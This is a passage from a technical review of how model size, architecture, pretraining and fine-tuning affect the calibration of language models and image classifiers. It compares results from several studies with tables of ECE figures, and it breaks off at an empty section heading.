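Judging its own answers was harder for the model than judging answers written by people. When the prompt contained only six general examples written by the researchers, the 52-billion-parameter model rated almost all of its own answers to arithmetic problems, right or wrong, as more than 50% likely to be correct. With 20 examples taken from the test itself, its calibration became reasonably good. Showing it several of its other attempts at the same question also helped, mainly where the answers were short.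 Smaller models sometimes looked well calibrated in these tests only because they got nearly every coding or mathematics problem wrong and gave nearly every answer a low probability.

In the last group of experiments, Kadavath and colleagues trained the models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia questions, the larger models were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, and the smallest had the highest error. This calibration did not carry over reliably to other tasks. On LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage, the largest model's predictions were far too low and had a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training lowered the score to 0.108. Even the largest model therefore still needed training data that resembled the task.

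### Size in later language models

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested Pythia, a family of eight language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The comparison across sizes is particularly well controlled because Pythia's developers trained every model on the same text in the same order. On MMLU, every Pythia model scored only slightly better than chance, but ECE fell steadily with size.

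Accuracy barely changed, so the improvement must have come from confidence, and the larger models did give lower probabilities to their answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these models may be more aware of what they cannot do. The improvement is weak evidence for this, because a model that gave every answer a confidence of about 25% would also have an ECE near zero on this four-option test.

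When the Pythia models predicted the next word of ordinary text, their ECE was below 10% at every size and size made little difference, as one would expect if pretraining itself produces the calibration. Size helped more when the next word was the name of something in a Wikipedia passage, which requires factual knowledge. Zhu and colleagues also followed the 1.4-billion-parameter model through pretraining, and its ECE on MMLU kept falling until a small rise at the end. Calibration improved steadily with size in LLaMA-2, OPT and FLAN-T5, while the original LLaMA had outliers.

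Results for more recent models are mixed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested a smaller and a larger base language model from each of three families on MMLU. It measured confidence in every answer option in three ways: the probability of the option's letter, P(True), and a percentage stated by the model. The table shows how ECE changed from the smaller model to the larger.

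| Family | Parameters | Letter | P(True) | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8 to 70 billion | 6.6% to 5.7% | 19.1% to 2.7% | 34.8% to 17.3% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 4 to 30 billion | 4.3% to 4.0% | 16.4% to 13.3% | 45.4% to 40.4% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 4 to 27 billion | 6.2% to 10.3% | 2.1% to 4.3% | 45.6% to 52.1% |

Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 improved on all three measures, although their gains with letters are small enough to be noise. Gemma 3 got worse on all three. With letters, the method Kadavath and colleagues used, a seven- to ninefold increase in size now seems to make little consistent difference, possibly because even the smaller models were already fairly well calibrated, leaving less room for improvement.

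*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured whether models' confidence in the meaning of an answer, rather than its exact wording, matched their accuracy. The models had 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base language models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, and size made no significant difference. This is good evidence that pretraining produces calibration, and some evidence that a model doesn't have to be large to be well calibrated.

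### Question formats, long text and post-training

Supporters of the view claim that large language models are calibrated only under some conditions of use. Kadavath and colleagues limited their main result to questions "in the right format", and finding that format can take some work. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tried four prompts that asked for a letter. Base language models put an average of 59% of their probability on the four answer letters with the best prompt and 16% with the worst. For the base Gemma 3 27B model, none of the letters appeared among the 20 most likely next tokens under any of the prompts. They also found substantially higher ECE on mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions than on MMLU, so good results on MMLU may not extend to tasks that need several steps of reasoning.

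*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) examined calibration over long text. It compared a model's average uncertainty about each next word in text it generates with its average loss on human-written text. In a calibrated model the two match. In base language models, uncertainty rose above the loss as the generated text grew longer, because small errors accumulated. For stories and encyclopedia articles, this gap shrank very slowly with model size, up to 72 billion parameters. At the rate Cao and colleagues consider typical, closing nine-tenths of it would take ten billion times as much training data. The gap shrank faster for computer code, where rare words make up less of the text.

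The largest limitation is that most of the evidence leaves out post-training. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a model that had undergone preference training, in which reinforcement learning rewards the kinds of response people prefer, and found it badly overconfident. They had expected this, because such training concentrates a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. Dividing the model's scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests, so in this case preference training had mostly exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it.

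They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that no single temperature could correct. Post-training has since become much more extensive, and it raised the letter-based ECE of all six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested. The view therefore applies most directly to base language models, which few people use without further training.

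## The view that architecture and training matter more than size

Researchers who hold this view argue that calibration depends mainly on a model's architecture and training, and that these also determine whether a larger version is better or worse calibrated than a smaller one. The strongest evidence comes from image classifiers. Developers have released hundreds of models that sort photographs into the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, so researchers can test them all on the same images.

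### Size within and between model families

Minderer and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families, including three that were both accurate and well calibrated by earlier standards. BiT is a family of ResNets with 26 to 937 million parameters. ResNets are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters that respond to neighbouring pixels. The Vision Transformer (ViT) instead cuts the image into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them. MLP-Mixer also works on patches but combines them with fully connected layers. All the models were trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet except CLIP, which classified the images zero-shot.

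Within most families, the larger models made fewer errors but had slightly higher ECE. For example, a larger ViT had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, while a smaller one had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010. At any given accuracy, ViT models had lower ECE than BiT models, whatever their size, so size cannot fully explain the difference in calibration between the two families.

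The ResNeXt-WSL family, trained on billions of social media images labelled only by their hashtags, was the exception to this pattern. Its larger versions were both more accurate and better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues did not investigate why.

The trend within families is also small enough for the choice of measurement to reverse it. Among the BiT models, ECE could rise or fall with accuracy, depending on the number of groups used to calculate it. Noise inflates ECE more in less accurate models, so it cannot explain why the larger models had higher ECE in the main results. The differences between families are more reliable, because the same models nearly always offered the best combinations of accuracy and calibration, whichever version of ECE was used.

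On shifted data, the effect of size reversed in most families. Minderer and colleagues used ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity. As the corruption became more severe, ECE generally rose, but it rose more slowly in larger models, which ended up better calibrated than smaller ones. The same family can therefore support either of the first two views, depending on the test images. ViT and MLP-Mixer also deteriorated more slowly than the other families. The models with the best combinations of accuracy and ECE on ordinary ImageNet images remained the best on three other shifted datasets, of newly collected photographs, artistic renditions, and photographs chosen because they fooled a ResNet.

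Minderer and colleagues also tested whether larger models' worse in-domain calibration would matter in practice. They compared the largest BiT model with the smallest. The largest had an error rate eight percentage points lower but an ECE 0.009 higher. In their scenario, a user can reject a doubtful prediction for a fixed penalty, for instance by sending a scan to a doctor. The larger model gave a lower total penalty unless the user rejected more than about 70% of predictions.

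### Why temperature scaling comes first

Minderer and colleagues mostly compared model families by their ECE after temperature scaling, because average overconfidence or underconfidence often reflects a training choice, such as the length of training. The results for MLP-Mixer, ViT and BiT overlapped before scaling, but afterwards the families separated and the relationship between accuracy and ECE within each family became clearer.

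Calibration results can be misleading before temperature scaling, as the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family shows. These models were strongly underconfident on ordinary images. Corruption tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so it cancelled out some of their underconfidence. Their ECE therefore fell as corruption became more severe, which could be mistaken for unusual robustness. After temperature scaling, their ECE rose with corruption, as it did for the other models.

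This was the only family in the study whose developers had used label smoothing, so Minderer and colleagues tested its effect by training one network with different amounts. Before temperature scaling, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on how corrupted the images were. After scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. This qualifies the earlier finding by Müller, Kornblith and Hinton that label smoothing improves calibration. Smoothing seems to help by lowering average confidence, which temperature scaling can do more precisely.

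Temperature scaling matters even more for comparisons of newer models. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three recent architectures (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) and three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin). The recent models were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than ViT (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a much higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE (0.016 against 0.021).

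On newly collected ImageNet photographs, the unscaled ECE of the recent models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Hekler and colleagues attribute the fall to the cancelling effect that Minderer and colleagues described. In their tests, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.034 on the most severely corrupted images when the temperature had been fitted on ordinary ones.

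### The pretraining test and the case for architecture

If size does not explain the differences between families, the amount of pretraining might. Minderer and colleagues tested this by comparing BiT models pretrained on three datasets and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives ECE after temperature scaling for two model sizes.

| Pretraining images | BiT-R50x1 (26 million parameters) | BiT-R101x3 (388 million parameters) |
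|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

The smaller model's ECE hardly changed, although the largest dataset had more than 200 times as many images as the smallest. The larger model's ECE rose and then fell. Pretraining on more images did make the models more accurate, especially the larger ones.

These models also differed in pretraining length, so Minderer and colleagues trained more models, varying the number of images and the number of training steps separately. The number of images again had no consistent effect. Longer pretraining cut the error rate of BiT-R101x3 from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028. Longer pretraining therefore moved the model along its family's curve, much as greater size did.

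Minderer and colleagues found that neither size nor the amount of pretraining explained the gap, so they suspected architecture. The two best-calibrated families, ViT and MLP-Mixer, do not use convolutions, so they lack the built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. The researchers presented this explanation as speculation. It rests on elimination, and they ruled out only two of the many ways in which the families differ.

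Some of their own results suggest that training matters instead. BiT, SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL are all types of ResNet, but BiT was better calibrated at a given accuracy than SimCLR, which was pretrained without labels, and ResNeXt-WSL, which was trained on hashtags. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* lists label noise as a cause of miscalibration, which could explain the result for ResNeXt-WSL.

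Later work has weakened the case against convolutions. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, added ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that did not exist when Minderer and colleagues did their study. It borrows many design features and training methods from transformers, but not attention. All the models in the calibration comparison were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned on standard ImageNet. The most accurate convolutional network was better calibrated than the most accurate transformer on in-domain images, but neither type was consistently better calibrated once shifted data were included.

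*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), a broader comparison, found almost no difference in calibration between recent convolutional networks and transformers with nearly the same number of parameters. The average calibration error was 0.0048 for the convolutional networks and 0.0046 for the transformers. These figures combine ECE with a related measure, so they are not comparable with the ECE values above. Hesse and colleagues advise caution because they could not match the two groups on everything else.

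Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned two convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) and two transformers (ViT and BEiT) on four medical datasets of ultrasound, X-ray, skin and retinal images, with about 800 to 110,000 images each. The convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated on all four. The researchers suggest that detecting local patterns suits medical scans, where the signs of disease are often subtle. If they are right, architecture affects calibration, but the best architecture depends on the task.

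The same experiment suggests that training explains the recent models' robustness to shifted data. ConvNeXt and BEiT had been unusually stable on ImageNet, but after fine-tuning on the skin images, their ECE rose with corruption. The architectures had not changed, so Hekler and colleagues credit the earlier stability to training methods, particularly pretraining on large numbers of similar images.

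Differences in accuracy complicate some of these comparisons. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026), ConvNeXt-T had lower ECE than ViT-B/16 in four comparisons, both on subtypes of each class seen in training and on new ones. In one comparison, ConvNeXt-T's ECE was 4.1% on familiar subtypes and 25.4% on new ones, while ViT-B/16's was 8.4% and 33.8%. But ConvNeXt-T was also more accurate in all four, by 7 to 18 percentage points on familiar subtypes, so its lower ECE may not come from the architecture itself.

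### What 523 classifiers show about size

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested 523 released ImageNet classifiers. Across the whole collection, ECE had no notable correlation with parameter count or accuracy. Hesse and colleagues likewise found no significant correlation between parameter count and calibration error in 326 models.

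Within families, however, Galil and colleagues often found strong correlations between size and calibration, though the direction differed between families. The table shows how closely the ranking of a family's models by size matched their ranking by calibration. A value of 1 means the larger model was always better calibrated, and −1 means it was always worse.

| Family | Type | Models | Correlation between size and better calibration |
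|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT | Transformer | 28 | 0.94 |
| NFNet | Convolutional | 13 | 0.81 |
| ResNet | Convolutional | 33 | 0.03 |
| EfficientNet | Convolutional | 50 | −0.29 |
| ViT (best training recipes) | Transformer | 31 | −0.67 |
| BiT | Convolutional | 8 | −0.85 |
| RegNetX | Convolutional | 12 | −0.96 |

This is probably the best evidence that size has no general effect on the calibration of image classifiers. Calibration gets worse with size in RegNetX but better in XCiT, so testing only one of these families would be misleading. The difference in direction is not explained by whether a model is a convolutional network or a transformer, since both types appear at both ends of the table.

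The correlations compare rankings, so a value near 1 or −1 shows a consistent order but not necessarily a large difference in ECE. They also appear to use the models' original confidences, so some correlations may reflect average overconfidence or underconfidence that temperature scaling would remove. When Galil and colleagues repeated the comparison between families after temperature scaling, the order of the families stayed similar, but most of the gap between the worst families and the rest disappeared.

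### The effect of training methods

Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of models that had the same architecture and training except for one method. Knowledge distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher" model, improved ECE the most. It greatly improved the students' calibration even when the teacher was much worse calibrated, which Galil and colleagues could not explain. Distillation also nearly eliminated the correlation between size and better calibration among XCiT models, which was 0.94 for the 28 undistilled models and 0.02 for the 28 distilled ones.

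The ViT results show even more clearly that architecture alone does not determine calibration. Galil and colleagues compared seven training recipes for ViT. Three produced the best models in the study, including a tiny ViT with an ECE of 0.0054, while the other four produced ordinary ones. Larger ViTs tended to be worse calibrated under the three successful recipes (−0.67) but better calibrated under the other four (0.41). The researchers grouped the recipes by how well the resulting models performed, so this reversal needs confirmation on other models.

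Galil and colleagues looked for an ingredient that the three successful recipes shared, and the only plausible candidate was batch size, the number of images the model processes before each update of its weights. All three recipes used 4,096, and the others used 2,048 or fewer, but Galil and colleagues doubted that this could account for such a large gap. Pretraining was not the shared ingredient, because one of the three did without it. Heavy data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) was an unlikely explanation because two of the three did not use it. The optimizer was probably not the cause either, since successful and unsuccessful recipes used the same one.

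Hesse and colleagues found that training recipes matter for other architectures too. They compared 19 models trained in the standard way with versions of the same models trained with a newer recipe. The average calibration error was 0.0044 with standard training, 0.0026 after 300 epochs of the newer recipe and 0.0048 after 100 epochs. Longer training improved calibration here, whereas longer pretraining had made BiT's calibration worse.

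### Models trained from scratch

The studies so far mostly compare released models on ImageNet. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, instead trained 420 classifiers on eight smaller tasks, including identifying animals in photographs from wildlife cameras and grading eye disease. The shifted data came from real changes, such as a different hospital, scanner or country. For each task, they trained six architectures from random weights and fine-tuned four or five models that other developers had pretrained on large image collections.

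Roschewitz and colleagues found that the pretrained models were better calibrated on shifted data, whichever recalibration method was applied. Since these models were also larger than most of the others, the researchers checked whether size was responsible. Among the models trained from scratch, calibration tended to get worse as size increased. They then compared a ViT-B trained from scratch with one that started from the pretrained weights of DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled images. The pretrained version was better calibrated, and since both versions had the same architecture and size, the improvement must have come from pretraining.

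The evidence about size is weaker because only two of the six models trained from scratch, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, share an architecture. The others were EfficientNet, MobileNet, ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B. ViT-B has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50, but it is also the only transformer, so its poorer calibration could come from its size or from the difficulty of training a transformer on a small dataset.

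Roschewitz and colleagues found that pretraining improved calibration compared with no pretraining. This is compatible with Minderer and colleagues' finding that 300 million pretraining images gave no better calibration than 1.3 million, because that comparison was between two amounts of pretraining.

The amount of labelled data for the task also differed. The smallest pretraining set for BiT was ImageNet, which was also the fine-tuning dataset. Those BiT models were therefore trained only on images from the task, but there were 1.3 million of them, all labelled. Roschewitz and colleagues' training sets were much smaller, with about 35,000 images for eye disease and 272,000 for tissue samples. Both results make sense if pretraining mainly protects a model from overfitting a small dataset and adds little when labelled images are plentiful.

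This explanation would also reconcile the findings of Minderer and colleagues on size with those of Guo and colleagues. Minderer's group found that larger models were better calibrated on shifted data, but most of their models were pretrained on very large datasets. Large models trained from scratch on small datasets should be more prone to the overfitting that Guo's group described.

Other evidence on the explanation is mixed. Galil and colleagues compared eight pairs of ViTs trained on ImageNet, with one model in each pair pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and found that pretraining improved ECE only slightly, which fits the explanation. Hesse and colleagues, however, found that training on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet alone cut average calibration error from 0.0048 to 0.0026 in convolutional networks and from 0.0046 to 0.0027 in transformers. Part of the disagreement may come from average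 overconfidence or underconfidence, which temperature scaling would have removed, but no study has tested this directly.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

A new model family usually combines a new architecture with more data, a different loss function and different augmentation. Even the seven ViT recipes, which share an architecture, differ in optimizer, batch size, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), augmentation and, in one case, loss function. Comparing released families can therefore show that something other than size affects calibration, but can't identify which difference is responsible.

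Researchers could in principle settle the question by training each architecture at several sizes and varying the data, loss and augmentation one at a time. Hekler and colleagues call such a study necessary but beyond the scope of their own, because it would require large-scale training. Using the same recipe for every architecture would not guarantee a fair comparison. Pinto and colleagues cite an earlier study that matched a transformer's training to a ResNet's by cutting it from 300 epochs to 100 and removing some augmentation. The transformer then performed well below its usual level.

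If this view is right, calibration should differ more between RoBERTa, T5 and CLIP than between the base and large versions of each, and the large version may be better calibrated in one family and worse in another. Even if both predictions hold, the reason will be hard to identify, because the three families differ in architecture, pretraining data and training objective, and researchers obtain the models' confidences in different ways.

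## Base and large language models after fine-tuning

When a smaller and a larger version of the same language model are fine-tuned on the same labelled examples, the larger should have the higher ECE if size harms calibration and the lower ECE if size helps. If architecture and training matter more than size, the two versions should differ less from each other in ECE than from other model families.

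The effect of model size on calibration depends mainly on the test data. When the test data come from the same source as the training data, larger models are usually about as well calibrated as smaller ones, or slightly worse. On shifted data, larger models are usually better calibrated. There are exceptions in both directions, and some show that how a developer fine-tunes a model can affect calibration more than its size does.

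### Five sizes of BERT

Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, compared BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, with four smaller versions of BERT, the smallest of which has 2 layers and 4 million parameters. All five models share a type of architecture and pretraining data, so they differ mainly in size. Dan and Roth fine-tuned each one for two to four epochs, without weight decay, and averaged the results over five runs.

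They also included ALBERT, which uses the same weights in all 12 of its layers and so has only 12 million parameters. They trained every model on SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and tested it on both SNLI and MNLI, which covers many genres of speech and writing. The table shows the results.

| Model | SNLI accuracy | SNLI ECE | MNLI accuracy | MNLI ECE | MNLI ECE, temperature scaling | MNLI ECE, label smoothing |
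|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 82.1% | 2.6% | 47.7% | 19.6% | 18.3% | 3.7% |
| 4 layers, narrower | 86.7% | 3.6% | 56.6% | 15.6% | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| 4 layers, wider | 87.2% | 3.6% | 57.6% | 14.6% | 11.2% | 6.8% |
| 8 layers | 88.7% | 4.5% | 63.1% | 15.4% | 9.4% | 6.9% |
| BERT-base (12 layers) | 89.3% | 2.7% | 69.9% | 7.3% | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| ALBERT (12 layers) | 89.1% | 0.9% | 67.1% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 4.2% |

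On SNLI, the smallest and largest versions of BERT had almost the same ECE, and the 8-layer model had the highest. On MNLI, the 2-layer model's ECE was nearly three times that of BERT-base.

The mismatch between training and test data caused nearly all of the 2-layer model's calibration disadvantage relative to BERT-base on MNLI. When Dan and Roth trained the models on MNLI itself, the 2-layer model had an ECE of 3.6% and BERT-base had 4.7%. Training on SNLI instead raised the 2-layer model's ECE on MNLI by 16 percentage points and BERT-base's by 2.5.

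#### In-domain results on six datasets

Dan and Roth measured in-domain calibration on six datasets, and the 2-layer model had a lower ECE than BERT-base on four of them. If large models are worse calibrated because they overfit, their disadvantage should be greatest where labelled data are scarce. The results weakly support this prediction. BERT-base's ECE was 2.1 points higher than the 2-layer model's on a grammar dataset with 8,551 training examples (4.3% against 2.3%) and 3.6 points higher on 67,349 film-review sentences (8.1% against 4.5%). With 549,368 SNLI examples, the difference was only 0.1 points. However, BERT-base was slightly better calibrated on 46,667 pairs of tweets.

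The smaller datasets have only 532 test examples for grammar and 911 for film reviews. With 532 examples, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 2% or 3% by chance. Dan and Roth's conclusion that small models are as well calibrated as BERT-base on familiar data is reasonable, but the ranking of model sizes on any one dataset is unreliable.

#### Why the small models did worse on shifted data

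The small models were probably overconfident on MNLI because their confidence fell too little, not because it rose. The gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy cannot be larger than its ECE, and the two are equal if the model is overconfident in every group. If that was the case here, the 2-layer model's average confidence fell from about 85% on SNLI to 67% on MNLI, while its accuracy fell from 82% to 48%. BERT-base's confidence fell from 92% to 77%, and its accuracy from 89% to 70%. The 2-layer model's confidence would then have fallen more than BERT-base's, but much less than its own accuracy.

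The results of Dan and Roth's other test on shifted data fit this explanation. They trained the models on pairs of Quora questions and tested them on pairs of tweets. All the models, including ALBERT, were between 86.0% and 87.4% accurate on the tweets. Their calibration also differed little, with an ECE of 8.9% for the 2-layer model and 7.6% for BERT-base.

#### Two attempts at correction

Dan and Roth chose each temperature using held-out data from the training source. They write that the small models' disadvantage on shifted data shrank after temperature scaling but did not disappear. That is true of the tweets, but on MNLI the gap between the 2-layer model and BERT-base grew from 12.4 to 14.3 points. The 2-layer model was already close to calibrated on SNLI, so a temperature fitted there could do little to reduce its overconfidence on MNLI.

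Label smoothing reversed the ranking, giving the 2-layer model a lower ECE than BERT-base on MNLI (3.7% against 5.0%) and on the tweets (5.1% against 7.1%). Larger models may therefore be better calibrated on shifted data only when they are fine-tuned without label smoothing. Smoothing also raised accuracy on MNLI, from 48% to 57% for the 2-layer model and from 70% to 71% for BERT-base. Because it reduces confidence everywhere, it probably helps most where a model is most overconfident. On familiar data, it worked less well than temperature scaling for every model.

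ALBERT's results suggest that the number of parameters is not the main influence on calibration. ALBERT has about a ninth as many parameters as BERT-base, but its ECE on MNLI was only about one point higher before correction, and it was nearly as accurate. ALBERT was pretrained separately, though, so sharing weights between layers may not explain these results.

### Base and large versions of five models

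Dan and Roth tested no model larger than BERT-base, but Xiao and colleagues compared the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. The base versions have 109 to 140 million parameters and the large ones 335 to 350 million.

They used three tasks, each with its own shifted test set. For sentiment analysis, they trained on film reviews and used restaurant reviews as the shifted set. For inference, they trained on MNLI and shifted to SNLI, the reverse of Dan and Roth's arrangement. For commonsense reasoning, they trained on SWAG and shifted to HellaSWAG, as Desai and Durrett had. They fine-tuned each model for up to five epochs with early stopping, tuned the learning rate for each combination of model and dataset, and repeated every run with six random seeds.

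On familiar data, the large versions tended to have slightly higher ECE than the base versions in sentiment analysis and inference, but on shifted data they had lower ECE. They also made fewer errors in both settings, and Xiao and colleagues recommend the large version to anyone with the resources to run it. Minderer and colleagues had found a similar reversal between familiar and shifted data in most families of image classifier.

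The small in-domain penalty is consistent with the view that larger networks overfit more. Early stopping should limit that overfitting, which may be why the penalty was slight. The results under distribution shift agree better with the view that scale helps. Larger models did better both when moving from captions to varied text and in the reverse direction, so their advantage is not limited to one direction of transfer between the inference datasets.

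#### The commonsense exception

In commonsense reasoning (SWAG), the large versions were significantly better calibrated even on familiar data. Xiao and colleagues take this to mean that larger models are more aware of their uncertainty when they reason, but they did not test that explanation. The amount of labelled data does not explain the exception, because SWAG's 73,546 training examples fall between the 25,000 for film reviews and the 392,702 for MNLI.

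A simpler possibility is that commonsense questions draw more on knowledge from pretraining, so a larger model gains more accuracy on them. Xiao and colleagues found that errors and ECE rose and fell together on shifted data. If they also did so on SWAG, the exception would have the same cause as large models' advantage on shifted data, but this too needs testing.

### Differences between families

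Xiao and colleagues also compared the base versions of the five models, which have similar numbers of parameters but differ in their pretraining.

| Model | Pretraining text | Pretraining task |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 16GB | Fill in masked words; judge whether one sentence follows another |
| RoBERTa | 161GB | Fill in masked words, with different words masked on each pass |
| DeBERTa | 85GB | The same as RoBERTa, with a modified attention mechanism |
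| XLNet | 161GB | Predict words in a shuffled order |
| ELECTRA | 161GB | Detect which words another network has replaced |

ELECTRA had the lowest ECE, or close to it, on all three tasks and on both familiar and shifted data. It also had the fewest pairs of predictions in which the wrong answer received more confidence than the right one. BERT had a higher ECE on familiar data than RoBERTa, DeBERTa, XLNet and ELECTRA in every task. XLNet's ECE rose the most on shifted data. The order of the other models was fairly consistent across tasks and test sets.

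This consistency supports the view that architecture and training matter, although it does not show which part of the training is responsible. Xiao and colleagues suggest three explanations:

- A larger pretraining corpus may improve calibration, since BERT had the least text and the worst in-domain ECE.
- Predicting words in a shuffled order may leave XLNet vulnerable to shifted data.
- ELECTRA may benefit from learning from every word of its input, and from never seeing the artificial mask symbol that BERT and RoBERTa see during pretraining.

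They tested none of these explanations, because they could not afford to pretrain new models with other combinations of text and task. The first explanation cannot be complete, because RoBERTa, XLNet and ELECTRA had the same amount of pretraining text but did not behave alike.

The ranking also does not hold for every task. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, fine-tuned several models on SQuAD, a set of English questions whose answers are short passages of an accompanying text. BERT and RoBERTa marked where the answer began and ended, while T5 and BART wrote it out. The researchers calculated each model's confidence by comparing its score for its answer with its scores for other candidates.

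| Model | Exact answers on SQuAD | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 76.6% | 4.1% |
| RoBERTa | 82.3% | 6.5% |
| T5 | 80.7% | 5.4% |
| BART | 84.1% | 29.2% |
| mBART (multilingual BART) | 77.1% | 8.1% |

RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT here but had a higher ECE, whereas it had the lower ECE in Xiao and colleagues' in-domain tests. BART was the most accurate model and by far the worst calibrated. T5 also generates its answers as text, and mBART is a multilingual counterpart of BART, so neither the answer format nor the general design explains BART's poor calibration. The difference of more than 20 points between such similar models is far larger than the effects of size in most of these studies, though it may be partly due to a problem with how this BART model was fine-tuned.

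### Small labelled datasets

If the overfitting explanation is right, models fine-tuned on more labelled examples should be better calibrated. In *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base for ten epochs on three small datasets, once with all the training examples and once with a tenth of them. They tested the models only on familiar data.

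| Dataset | Training examples | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question) | 490 | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| TREC | 4,900 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 700 | 8.8% | 7.4% |
| SST-2 | 7,000 | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups (topics) | 910 | 23.4% | 11.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 9,100 | 14.0% | 9.5% |

ECE fell on all three datasets, as the explanation predicts, but on TREC the extra data lowered it mainly by preventing errors rather than by making the model more cautious. With all of TREC, RoBERTa-base was wrong on 2.6% of questions and had an ECE of 2.4%. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was 99.8%, which is close to the end point that Carrell and colleagues describe for networks that fit their training data completely. The comparison also does not isolate the amount of data, because ten passes over ten times as many examples means ten times as much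 training.

Changing the loss function improved calibration without adding any data. On the full 20 Newsgroups set, Kim and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on the Brier score and added a penalty for confident predictions. RoBERTa-base's ECE fell from 9.5% to 6.8%, while its accuracy hardly changed (from 86.0% to 85.8%). When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base with cross-entropy, its ECE was higher on shifted data than on familiar data, but with label smoothing or a Brier loss it was lower on shifted data.

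#### Flan-T5 large and XL

When models are fine-tuned on even fewer examples, the effect of size on calibration is mixed. *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compares Flan-T5 large, with 783 million parameters, and Flan-T5 XL, with 2.85 billion. Flan-T5 is a version of T5 trained to follow instructions on many tasks. The table gives ECE in zero-shot use and after fine-tuning.

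| Dataset | Training examples | Large, zero-shot | Large, fine-tuned | XL, zero-shot | XL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 (film reviews, five ratings) | 50 | 14.2% | 40.3% | 23.1% | 16.9% |
| Hate speech | 50 | 31.8% | 35.4% | 23.1% | 10.5% |
| Manifestos (political topics) | 800 | 43.2% | 20.1% | 45.1% | 11.2% |

In zero-shot use, the larger model was worse calibrated on SST-5 and slightly worse on Manifestos, but better on hate speech. After fine-tuning, it was better calibrated on all three datasets.

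On SST-5, fine-tuning on 50 examples lowered the large model's accuracy from 52.6% to 50.6% and almost tripled its ECE. Assuming it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence after fine-tuning was about 91%. The fine-tuned XL model was only slightly more accurate than the large one, at 52.9%, but on the same assumption its average confidence was about 70%. Its better calibration therefore came mostly from lower confidence.

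Size may not be the reason for the XL model's lower confidence. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the XL model with LoRA but do not describe using it for the large model. The XL model's advantage could therefore come from having fewer trainable parameters, which would fit the argument that surplus parameters encourage overfitting. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to fine-tune both sizes with and without LoRA.

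Some of the published figures are also doubtful. Li and colleagues report that Flan-T5 large had a zero-shot accuracy of 94.7% and an ECE of 0.907 on SST-2, which has two labels. This ECE is almost certainly a mistake. With two labels, the chosen one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a group's confidence can fall below its accuracy by at most 0.5. Confidence can exceed accuracy by more than 0.5 only in groups where most answers are wrong, and the model was wrong on just 5.3% of the sentences. Its reported average loss of 0.147 also corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.86 for the correct label. The figures for RTE, the other two-label task, have the same problem. The XL model's zero-shot ECE is given as exactly 0.2309 on both SST-5 and hate speech, and one of these may be a copying error.

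### Shifts between languages

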